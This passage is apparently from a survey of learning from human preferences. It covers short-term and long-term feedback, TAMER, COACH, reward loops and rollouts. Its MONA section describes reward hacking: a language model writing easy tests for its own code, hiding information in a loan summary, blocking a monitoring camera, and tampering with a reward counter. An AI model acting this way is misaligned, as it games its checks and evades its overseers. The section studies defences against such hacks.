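| 1 | 5 | 0 | 88% | 99% | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% | Left |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | 88% | 99% | Left |

The evaluator's choices between x and y now distinguish Task 1 from Task 2, but only because the evaluator makes mistakes. A flawless evaluator would pick x every time in both tasks. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding result for comparisons of trajectories, which is that choices with this kind of noise reveal the sizes of rewards and not only their order, as noiseless choices do.

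They also caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. In the example, if x's reward were 8 instead of 5, the evaluator would pick it 99.97 per cent of the time instead of 99.3 per cent, and a learner would need hundreds of repetitions to detect the difference.

Repeating the comparison cannot distinguish Task 1 from Task 3, however many times it is done. The difference between x and y is 5 in both tasks, so the evaluator's choices follow the same probabilities. But going right in Task 3 yields at most 1, so left is best. The learner can infer from the evaluator's strong preference for x that a lot depends on the choice in R, but not whether R offers a large gain or carries the risk of a large loss.

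### An arbitrary amount per state

Tasks 1 and 3 are an instance of a general result. Take any reward function r and add an amount c(s) to the reward of every action in state s, with a different amount for each state if desired:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s)

The difference between two actions in the same state does not change, because c(s) cancels out:

r′(s, a) − r′(s, b) = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

Every within-state comparison therefore has the same outcome under r and r′, and the same probability if the answers are graded. Conversely, two reward functions that agree on every difference within a state can differ only by an amount that depends on the state alone. Unlimited graded comparisons of actions thus determine the rewards up to one arbitrary number per state.

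These numbers can change the best policy because different policies visit different states. Without discounting, the return of a trajectory changes by the sum of c over the states it passes through. Task 3 is Task 1 with c(R) = −4 and no change elsewhere. An amount added in s would make no difference, since every trajectory passes through s exactly once, but amounts in L and R affect only one route each. Starting from Task 1, right remains the best first action only if

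5 + c(R) > 2 + c(L)

and no within-state comparison provides any information about c(R) or c(L).

This ambiguity is harmless if the task ends after one action. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for training language models on comparisons, treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. But in that setting the prompt is the state and a single reply ends the task, so the policy doesn't affect which states come up.

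In longer tasks, a learner might try to settle the matter with a convention, such as assuming that the worst action in every state has reward 0. It would then treat Task 3 as Task 1, go right, and lose 1. If it assumed instead that the best action in every state has reward 0, it would go left in all three tasks and lose 3 in Task 1.

A reference action solves the problem if its reward is known. Suppose you can do nothing for one step in every state, and everyone agrees that doing nothing has a reward of 0. Graded comparisons with doing nothing then reveal the reward of every other action. Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices often fix the reward of one action in each state like this. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that the reward of an outside option may reasonably be set to zero. With short-term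 preferences, the assumed reward has to be correct, because the best policy can depend on it.

### Why long-term preferences avoid the problem

A long-term evaluator compares actions by Q*, which includes all later rewards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) and *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both model this kind of comparison, with the probability of each answer depending on the difference in Q* between two actions in the same state.

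A long-term evaluator's preferences still leave an arbitrary amount per state undetermined, but now in Q*. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state, and adding the same number to every action's Q* in a state doesn't change which is highest. Unlike a learner that plans with immediate rewards, this learner doesn't need to add up numbers from different states. In Task 1, Q* in s is 2 for left and 5 for right, so the model predicts that a long-term evaluator picks right 95 per cent of the time. In Tasks 2 and 3, Q* in s is 2 for left and 1 for right, so it predicts that the evaluator picks left 73 per cent of the time. The evaluator's more frequent choice in s is therefore the best first action in all three tasks.

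The learner still needs comparisons that adequately cover the range of states and actions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning* shows that picking the action with the highest estimated Q* works well with this coverage, and that guarantees are hard to obtain without it.

Economists reached a similar conclusion about choices that people make over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models in which a person's choice probabilities depend on Q, and note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), all of these reward functions are related by a change called potential-based shaping:

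r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Like the arbitrary amount c(s), the term −Φ(s) changes the reward of every action in a state by the same amount. The term γΦ(s′) compensates for this when the learner enters the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a change preserves the optimal policies. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses this result to define when two rewards are equivalent.

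Applying this to Task 1 with Φ(R) = 4 and Φ = 0 everywhere else lowers the rewards of x and y by 4, to 1 and −4, as in Task 3. But the reward for going right rises from 0 to 4, so right followed by x still has a return of 5 and is still best. A long-term evaluator answers exactly as in the original Task 1. A short-term evaluator now prefers right, because its immediate reward is 4 and the immediate reward for left is 2. So short-term preferences can differ between tasks with the same best policy, and can be identical in tasks with different best policies.

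Long-term preferences are also limited, because they determine what to do in the present environment but not the underlying rewards, which matter if the environment changes. Suppose right is rerouted to L, while each action keeps its reward. Left is now best under the original rewards of Task 1, with 2 against 0, but right is best under the shaped rewards, with 4 against 2. A learner that has only the old long-term preferences cannot tell which rewards apply. Skalse and colleagues prove more broadly that, when rewards may depend on the next state, knowing Q* in one environment places essentially no constraint on the expected reward of actions whose effects change.

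### One visit or several

State preferences compare different states directly, so they can help where short-term action preferences fail. Under Wirth and colleagues' translation, a state is better in the short term if one of its actions gives a higher reward than every action in the other state. In Task 1, R is better than s because x gives a reward of 5 and left gives 2. In Task 3, s is better than R because left gives 2 and x gives 1. One short-term state preference therefore distinguishes Task 1 from Task 3, which even unlimited graded action preferences could not do.

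Short-term state preferences don't determine how to trade quality against quantity. Suppose a learner can visit either state A once or state B twice. If each visit to A gives a reward of 3 and each visit to B gives 2, the evaluator prefers A, but the route through B is better because its total reward is 4. If A gives 5 instead, the evaluator still prefers A, and the route through A is now better. Wirth and colleagues describe this as the unresolved trade-off in short-term state preferences. Knowing how often the evaluator chooses A over B would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't reveal a constant added to every state's reward. That constant counts twice on the route through B, so it can change which route is better.

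*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) shows that even a complete ranking of rewards across all states may not determine the best long-term policy. In its example, which uses a discount factor of 0.5, a safe action gives a small reward and can be repeated indefinitely. A risky action gives a larger reward, but half the time it leads to a state where the learner must spend one step with zero reward.

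| Risky action pays | Safe action pays | Recovery step pays | Value of always taking the risk | Value of always playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 16 | 18 |

The rewards have the same order in both rows, but the better policy differs. A learner could avoid estimating the sizes of the rewards by always prioritizing the highest one, but it would then prefer one top reward to a hundred of the second-highest, which Weng considers questionable. The order is enough if there is only one non-zero reward value, as in a maze where every exit is equally good and nothing else counts. Changing the size of that reward multiplies every return by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

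In other tasks, the learner can ask about the trade-off directly. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) start from a known order of rewards and let the learner ask a tutor to compare sequences of them, such as one visit to state A against two visits to state B. They prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which is far more practical than asking about every possible sequence. But the tutor is then effectively comparing short trajectories, which requires some of the effort that short-term preferences were meant to save.

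### How much the future counts

So far the tasks with states L and R have had no discounting. With a discount factor γ, the return of going right and then choosing x in Task 1 is 5γ, and the return of going left is still 2. Going right is better only if γ is greater than 0.4. At γ = 0.3, it is worth only 1.5. As in the kitchen example, a learner that knew every reward would still need to know the discount factor to choose between left and right.

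Short-term preferences cannot reveal the discount factor, because it doesn't affect immediate rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about one-step segments. The learner infers the same reward function from them whatever the discount factor, but changing the discount factor often changes the best policy.

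A long-term evaluator's answers already reflect their own discount factor. If they use γ = 0.3, they prefer left in Task 1, and a learner that follows their answers does what they want without knowing γ. But the learner cannot recover γ from the answers alone, because a long-term evaluator who discounts heavily, a short-term evaluator in Task 1 and a patient evaluator in Task 2 all prefer left to right and x to y.

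Economists face the same problem when they study forward-looking choices. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that choices do not identify the discount factor unless researchers restrict the payoffs or the transitions. A common approach is to find something that changes future rewards but not current ones. In the example, an experimenter could tell the evaluator that x now gives a reward of 5 instead of 1. An evaluator who then switches from left to right is looking ahead, while one who stays with left is either judging by immediate reward or discounting the future heavily.

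*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) proves that one such restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single one.

### The cost of guessing wrong

A learner that receives only "left is better" usually can't run such a test, so it has to guess whether the evaluator meant better immediately or better in the long run. The table shows the loss from a wrong guess in Tasks 1 and 2, again without discounting. When the learner wrongly assumes the preferences are short-term, the loss also depends on the arbitrary amount it chooses for each state.

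| Task | Evaluator's standard | Evaluator's answer in s | Learner assumes | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short-term | Left | Long-term | 3 |
| 2 | Short-term | Left | Long-term | 0 |
| 1 | Long-term | Right | Short-term | 0 or 3 |
| 2 | Long-term | Left | Short-term | 0 or 1 |

If the learner mistakes a short-term preference for a long-term one, it follows the evaluator's answer and goes left. This happens to be right in Task 2, but in Task 1 the learner ends up with 2 instead of 5.

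The loss can be much larger in longer tasks. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with a good state and a bad state. Staying in the good state has a very small penalty, leaving it has no penalty, and every step in the bad state has a penalty of 1. A short-term evaluator prefers leaving the good state, and a learner that takes this as long-term advice goes to the bad one. If the penalty for staying is 0.01 per step, staying in the good state for 100 steps gives a total penalty of 1. Moving to the bad state and remaining there gives 99, and even returning to the good state at every opportunity, then leaving again, gives 50.

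The opposite mistake, taking a long-term preference for a short-term one, makes the learner count later rewards twice. In Task 1, a long-term evaluator prefers right because x gives a reward of 5 afterwards. The learner concludes that right itself gives a higher reward than left, then adds the reward it expects from x. It therefore overestimates the advantage of going right, which does no harm in Task 1. But if the learner also assumes low rewards in R or high ones in L, it may still go left and lose 3.

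In Task 2, a long-term evaluator prefers left to right and x to y. The learner treats both preferences as comparisons of immediate rewards, and the rewards of Task 1 fit them perfectly. It goes left and receives 2 if it infers the true rewards of Task 2, but goes right and receives only 1 if it infers those of Task 1.

A learner that mistakes long-term preferences for immediate rewards avoids this problem if it also ignores future rewards. It then picks the preferred action in each state, as the evaluator intended.

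According to Knox and colleagues, a learner can look ahead and still behave correctly if the best action in every state has a learned reward of exactly 0. The most it can earn from any state onward is then also 0, so it gains nothing by steering towards one state instead of another, and the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. True optimal advantages meet this condition, but learned estimates may not. In 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues shifted the estimates so that the best action in every state scored 0. A learner that treated these estimates as rewards then performed exactly like one that picked the highest-scoring action.

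Without the shift, small errors can add up when the learner can return to a state it has already visited. If the total reward around such a loop is positive, the learner can collect reward forever and never finish the task. If the total is negative for every loop, the learner tries to finish even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues found that performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which learner would do better in 73 of those. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these small environments, where a program generated all the preferences by the long-term standard.

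Despite these results, Knox and colleagues advise against shifting the estimates in practice, because the evaluator may have judged by immediate reward. With short-term preferences in Task 1, the shift sets left and x to 0, right to −2 and y to −5. The learner then goes left and loses 3.

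## When people judge an action, do they mean its immediate or its later effect?

Knowing what people usually mean by a judgement such as "left is better" would help a learner interpret it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person watched a learner act and praised or criticised its actions one at a time, often with two keys on a keyboard. Praise for a single action is ambiguous in the same way as a comparison between two, because it may refer to the action's immediate effect or its later one.

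### Two studies behind a common claim

According to Wirth and colleagues, feedback about immediate rewards is difficult to use, and feedback about the expected long-term return is preferable. They credit this observation to two studies in which a learner received human signals in addition to a programmed reward, but neither study compared the two kinds of feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot added each person's signals to the task's own reward and tried to maximise the discounted total. People used the signals both to comment on what the robot had just done and to steer what it did next. Someone who saw the robot standing at the sink might praise it to encourage it to wash up, but the robot would credit the praise to whatever it had done a moment earlier. Thomaz and Breazeal then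 gave people a way to provide guidance, and a second user study showed significant improvements on several measures. Their finding therefore concerns which action a signal refers to and leaves open how far ahead people look when they judge an action.

The later study, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), bears more directly on the claim. Knox and Stone tested four ways of combining a function that predicts the signal a person would give for each action with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates action values from the task's programmed reward.

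| Method | How the learner uses the predicted human signal |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds it to the task's reward at every step |
| Q augmentation | Adds it to the action value, both when learning and when choosing |
| Action biasing | Adds it to the action value only when choosing |
| Control sharing | Sometimes takes the action with the highest predicted signal |

The tasks were mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and cart pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing worked best. On both tasks, they achieved higher total reward and better final performance than learning from the programmed reward alone or following the human signal alone. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole, even at its best setting.

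One would expect this result if people's signals already include later effects, because adding such a signal to the reward counts the future twice, while using it to choose an action does not. But Knox and Stone suggest another explanation, that the better methods guide exploration directly and leave the learner free to estimate accurate values. They assumed, without testing, that human signals resemble action values. The signals also came from only two people for mountain car and one of the researchers for cart pole. The study therefore supports the survey's claim only indirectly, by showing that these signals work better as advice about which action to take than as extra reward.

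### TAMER: following the predicted signal

The assumption goes back to TAMER, a method for learning from human signals alone that Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The learner builds a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal a person would give for action a in state s, and repeats a short loop:

1. Predict the signal for every action available in the current state, and take the action with the highest prediction.
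2. Check whether the person has sent a signal h.
3. If so, calculate the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjust Ĥ to reduce it.
4. If not, leave Ĥ unchanged, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

The learner never adds up future signals. In Task 1 from the previous section, going left gives a reward of 2 immediately, while going right gives nothing at first but makes a reward of 5 available later. An evaluator who looks ahead praises going right and criticises going left, so the learner soon predicts a higher signal for going right and chooses it. The learner doesn't need to know about the later reward, because the evaluator has already taken it into account.

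TAMER also makes credit assignment easier, since an attentive person reacts within moments of seeing an action. The remaining difficulty is the person's reaction time. In mountain car, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread each signal over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained learners to play Tetris, and nineteen trained learners on mountain car. The Tetris learners cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, while a comparable method without human signals cleared 5 and needed 120 games to reach 50. In the first five episodes of mountain car, TAMER did better than a conventional algorithm tuned for 20 episodes. After that, the two performed similarly.

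The mountain car results also imply that the evaluators' signals reflected where the actions led. The task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal, whatever the car does, and the evaluators knew this. If they had reported immediate reward, they would have marked every action the same, and the learner would have had nothing to learn from. They could have judged where an action led from a rough sense that the car was gaining momentum, without calculating a return.

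### What happens when a learner adds up praise

If human signals were ordinary rewards, a learner should do better by also considering future signals. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested this by varying the discount factor γ. They noticed that earlier projects with human signals had mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas researchers rarely go below 0.9 with programmed rewards. TAMER, the extreme case, uses γ = 0.

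Knox and Stone suspected that people's tendency to praise was the reason. In Thomaz and Breazeal's cooking experiments, 16 of 18 people gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when the robot was generally at its worst. In two of Knox and Stone's own earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people gave more praise than criticism overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these people had Tetris learners that cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

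Generous praise can create the kind of endless loop described in the previous section. Suppose a learner is three steps from its goal in a corridor, and the evaluator gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. TAMER's learner compares +1 with −0.5 and walks to the goal. A learner that adds up future signals without discounting can step forward and back forever, gaining 0.5 per round trip, whereas walking to the goal earns only 3 in total. Some discounting may not prevent the loop. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth 2.71 and going back and forth is worth about 2.89, so the learner still loops. With γ = 0.7, the values are 2.19 and about 1.27, so it walks to the goal.

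Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They first looked for them using signals that 19 people had given to TAMER learners on the mountain car task. A learner that maximised the undiscounted sum of one person's signals performed as badly as possible, whichever of the 19 people the signals came from. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. Since these people had trained learners with γ = 0, they might have given different signals to a learner that looked ahead.

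Knox and Stone removed this objection in a second experiment, in which people trained the learners being tested. Online participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid world with 30 states, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned them to learners with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed data from 42 people. Learners with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water five times than learners with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The signals from 35 of the 42 people contained at least one positive circuit.

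People adapted their balance of praise and criticism, to some extent, to how the learner handled feedback. Everyone who trained a learner with γ = 0 gave more praise than criticism, but most who trained one with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism. One participant with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to praise and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

The loops were harmful because reaching the goal ended the praise. In another experiment with 107 people, Knox and Stone had the robot return to the start each time it found the water, and the learner treated the task as continuing. Reaching the goal then gave the robot a chance to earn more praise. Learners now performed about equally well at all discount factors below 1.

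Looking ahead even had an advantage in this version. Knox and Stone took the learners that had reached the water five times and started them from ten places off the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of these 19 found another way. Only one of 14 learners with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1 did so, and none with γ below 0.9. Some of the far-sighted learners had apparently learned where the goal was, as well as which steps people liked.

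These learners could update their estimates for all 30 states many times between steps, which is impossible in large tasks. When Knox and Stone used a method that concentrated its updates on states near the robot, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They think praise made familiar places look better than places the learner had never evaluated. They recommend that current applications ignore future signals and that researchers pursue learners that can use them.

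The same signals can work whether a learner treats them as immediate rewards or as action values, so these experiments don't show that people intend either one. If a person gives +1 for every step on the right route and −1 for every other step, a learner can follow the route by choosing the step with the highest signal or, in the continuing version, by maximising the discounted sum of signals.

### Praise relative to what the learner usually does

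A third possibility is that people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than the learner's current behaviour, so their feedback resembles an advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) reports evidence for this and proposes COACH, a training method based on it.

Suppose that in Task 1 the learner goes left and right equally often. In state R, it first chooses y, which gives 0, and later learns to choose x, which gives 5. The table shows the signals an evaluator would give for left and right under each of four readings.

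| What the signal expresses | While the learner chooses y | After it has learned x |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Left 2, right 0 | Left 2, right 0 |
| Optimal action value | Left 2, right 5 | Left 2, right 5 |
| Advantage over the current policy | Left +1, right −1 | Left −1.5, right +1.5 |
| Whether the action is the right one | Left wrong, right correct | Left wrong, right correct |

Under the advantage reading, the evaluator's preferred action changes even though the task stays the same. At first the learner would waste the opportunity in R, so it does better by going left. Preferring left at this stage therefore does not show that the evaluator is short-sighted.

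MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by showing them learners that followed good, average or bad policies fixed in advance. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people's feedback depended on the quality of the behaviour they had seen before. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal similarly observed that participants adjusted how they gave rewards and punishments as they formed an impression of the learner.

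Such feedback is difficult for TAMER, which predicts the evaluator's signal from the state and action alone. If an evaluator praises a mediocre action early on and criticises it once the learner can do better, TAMER has to fit two opposite signals to the same state and action. COACH uses each signal to adjust the current policy. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and the learner doesn't need to remember what feedback the action used to receive. MacGlashan and colleagues show that this method converges to a local optimum when feedback depends on the policy in this way, and they used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to Minecraft, with a learner that sees only pixels.

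The advantage reading does not easily explain why people give so much praise. Within each state, the advantages of a policy's actions average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes them. An evaluator who reported exact advantages would therefore give about as much criticism as praise. An improving learner could earn some extra praise if the evaluator were still comparing it with its old behaviour. But that can hardly explain why the eight people mostly praised Tetris learners that played very badly. They were presumably also encouraging the learners, or were generally reluctant to criticise.

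Even if people did report advantages, COACH could still behave suboptimally. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen whether feedback is based on the desired policy, the immediate reward or the advantage. The paper proposes a variant, episodic COACH, and proves that this variant converges under all three kinds of feedback.

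Adding up later signals can work whether the signals are immediate rewards or advantages. With immediate rewards, the learner needs the sum to take later effects into account. If the signals are exact advantages over its current policy, the later ones average to zero, so including them only adds noise. But real signals contain surplus praise, which doesn't cancel out and can lead to loops like Knox and Stone's. A proof for three idealised evaluators is encouraging, but people may not resemble any of them closely enough for it to apply.

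### Praise as a message

All of these methods treat a person's signal as a quantity, but people may instead use it to tell the learner whether its action was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, formalised this idea as an action-feedback model, in which praise means the action was correct and criticism means it was wrong. In the alternative, a reward-maximising model, people expect the learner to collect as much reward as possible and choose their signals accordingly.

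The two models make different predictions about loops. A person who expects the learner to maximise reward has to make sure that wandering off and coming back never yields a net gain in reward. Someone who is only marking actions as right or wrong has no reason to check this. They can create a rewarding loop without noticing, as in the corridor example, by praising every correct step generously and criticising a wrong one mildly.

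Ho, Littman and colleagues built a virtual animal-training task to distinguish the action-feedback model from the reward-maximising one. People responded to isolated actions in one experiment and to a learner that changed over time in another. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports that both experiments supported the action-feedback model. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) developed the comparison further in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, whose title states their conclusion.

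This reading explains Knox and Stone's results well, including the loops, TAMER's success without adding up signals, and some participants' reports that they rewarded the robot for doing what they would have done. It doesn't explain why feedback changes with the learner's skill, unless people also change what they consider worth saying. For example, a parent who praises a child for tying a shoelace correctly stops giving that praise after a few months, even though the child is still tying it correctly. The communication and advantage readings may therefore describe different parts of the same behaviour.

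In both cases, the evaluator has already decided whether the action was a good idea, so the learner shouldn't treat the signal as a reward and plan how to collect more of it. But a signal that an action was right doesn't show how far ahead the evaluator looked. This hardly matters in the grid world, because anyone can see the whole route to the water. In a task with delayed and hidden consequences, people could be just as communicative and still approve of the wrong action. These experiments provide much less evidence about that case.

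### Leaving the foresight to the evaluator on purpose

TAMER ignores future signals because its designers assumed that people had already considered the future. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", also leaves the future to the evaluator, but as a safety measure. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner finds a sequence of actions that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Each step may look harmless, so an evaluator who checks the steps one by one may not notice the plan.

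In MONA, every action receives a score with two parts:

score = rᴵ + rᴬ

The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The learner chooses the action with the highest score at each step, and what an action makes possible later counts only through the approval.

If the evaluator's estimates are accurate, the learner can act optimally without planning. In Task 1, the starting state and R are each worth 5, and L is worth 0. Going right gives no immediate reward and leads to a state of equal value, so it scores 0. Going left gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state worth 5 less, so it scores −3. These scores are the optimal advantages, and the learner goes right because that score is higher.

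We can add a third action in s that gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the learner can tamper with the reward counter and register 100. An ordinary learner that tries this action often enough discovers the 100 and comes to prefer it. The MONA evaluator sees no use in the action and estimates the resulting state to be worth 0, so the action scores −5. The action scores poorly even if the evaluator doesn't know that tampering is possible, as long as they don't approve of steps whose purpose they can't see.

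MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. If the learner could tamper with the counter directly in s, the immediate reward of 100 would outweigh any lack of approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they consider such hacks easier to address. They also say designers can adjust how much of the foresight comes from the learner's own optimisation.

MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward depends on passing its own tests. In the second, a model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan, so it can hide information in the summary. The third is a grid world where the learner pushes boxes into a hole while monitored by a camera, which a box can block. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step hacks, such as tests that were too easy or a blocked camera, and MONA avoided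 them. The first two settings have only two steps, so they show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about long projects.

MONA misses any good plan that the evaluator fails to recognise. If the evaluator in Task 1 wrongly believes that x gives 1 instead of 5, they value R at 1 and the starting state at 2. Going right then scores −1 and going left scores 0, so the learner goes left and gets 3 less than it could have. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually find the 5 by trial and error. More feedback can't easily correct this kind of mistake, because the learner rarely reaches the state that would reveal it.

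Results from Tetris give an idea of how large this loss can be, although they come from TAMER and not MONA. After three games, the TAMER learners, which relied on human judgement, were far ahead of every system Knox and Stone compared them with. Most people stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further. The best systems without human signals had learned nothing by their hundredth game, but after several thousand games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

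## How can simulated continuations supply the foresight that action preferences need?

TAMER and MONA depend on an evaluator who can tell where an action leads. If a simulator of the task exists, a program can compare two actions by setting the simulator to the state in question, taking the first action and letting a known policy continue from there. It then returns to the same state and repeats the process with the second action. Each continuation is called a rollout. The evaluator can then judge the actions by comparing their rollouts, which requires no foresight.

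### Rolling out every action

Fürnkranz and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called preference-based approximate policy iteration. It starts with a random policy and repeats a loop:

1. Choose a set of sample states.
2. In each one, try every available action several times, following the current policy afterwards until the task ends or the rollout reaches a length limit.
3. Compare the actions in pairs. If one action's rollouts are better than another's by more than chance would explain, record a preference for it in that state.
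4. Train a ranker on all the recorded preferences, so that it can order the actions in any state, including states outside the sample.
5. Make the top-ranked action in each state the new policy, and start again.

The ranker contains one small model for each pair of actions, which makes 36 models for nine actions. Each model casts a weighted vote between its two actions, and the policy takes the action with the most votes.

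The recorded preferences are long-term, but they depend on the policy that the rollouts followed. That policy may be far from optimal, so the loop has to repeat. In the kitchen example, suppose the starting policy is to leave the pan and always go out for breakfast.

| State | Returns in round 1 | Preferred | Returns in round 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, dirty pan | Wash −25, leave −20 | Leave | Wash −5, leave −15 | Wash |
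| Morning, clean pan | Cook 0, go out −20 | Cook | Cook 0, go out −20 | Cook |
| Morning, crusted pan | Scrub −15, go out −20 | Scrub | Scrub −15, go out −20 | Scrub |

In round 1, leaving the pan is better, as it was earlier for the person who always goes out, but cooking and scrubbing are also better than going out. The rollouts in round 2 therefore include better mornings, and the evening preference reverses. The policy's return improves from −20 to −15 after the first round and to −5 after the second.

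This only works if the sample includes a morning with a clean pan, which the starting policy never reaches. Without such a morning, the learner might keep assuming that the person goes out even when the pan is clean, and washing would still look like a waste of five minutes. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that sampling only the states a policy visits can speed up learning in some tasks but miss the best solution in others.

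The rollouts also have to be long enough to show the consequences of an action. With numeric rewards, a learner can stop after one step and add its estimate of the next state's value to the reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues had no equivalent rule for passing a preference from one state back to the one before it, and they say a version that learns without a simulator would need one. They also leave open when preferences between actions in single states are enough to recover a policy that is best overall.

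### Tests on a pendulum and a car

An earlier algorithm by Lagoudakis and Parr used the same kind of rollouts but learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two of nine actions are equally good and both are clearly better than the other seven, the earlier algorithm discards the state, while the preference-based one can record 14 comparisons.

Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the two methods on two standard control problems. In the first, a cart has to keep a pendulum upright, and a policy succeeded if it did so for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds). In the second, the mountain car task described earlier, a policy succeeded if it got the car out of the valley in fewer than 75 steps. Both tasks normally have three actions: a push in either direction or no push. The researchers also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, which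 made neighbouring actions harder to tell apart. They ran each method 750 times on each version of a task, varying the number of sample states, the number of rollouts and the strictness of the statistical test.

The table shows the share of sampled states that produced any training data in the versions with up to nine actions.

| Task | Actions | One action must be better than all others | Any clear difference between two actions counts |
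|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

With nine actions on the pendulum, the preference-based method also recorded an average of about 20 of the 36 possible comparisons per sampled state. Using only comparisons with a proven best action would have given about two. As the number of actions rose to 17, the earlier algorithm's highest success rate fell, while the preference-based method's hardly changed.

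These tests used no human evaluators. The program compared actions by their average numeric return, which allowed a direct comparison with the earlier algorithm. The results show that a learner gains more from the same rollouts when it keeps every clear comparison, but not how well people judge rollouts.

In a version of the pendulum task with five actions, Fürnkranz and colleagues rolled out only two randomly chosen actions per state and visited more states. For the same number of recorded preferences, the learner did about equally well. It needed more simulated steps, because rolling out two actions in a state gives only one comparison, while rolling out all five gives up to ten. If simulation takes little compute and a person has to make each comparison, spreading the comparisons over many states should therefore do little harm to learning.

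### Treatment without a numeric reward

In a second study, Fürnkranz and colleagues used rollouts without a numeric reward, in a published simulation of chemotherapy where a patient receives one of four doses each month for six months. Higher doses shrink the tumour but increase toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity raise the risk of death. The original study used ordinary reinforcement learning, which required its designers to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death. Wirth and colleagues explain that a designer might want to put avoiding death above everything else, but the usual algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to choose a finite one, which is arbitrary.

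Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two simulated treatments:

- If the patient survives only one treatment, that treatment is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them.

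For each pair of doses in a state, the program compared ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. Otherwise, the pair added no training data.

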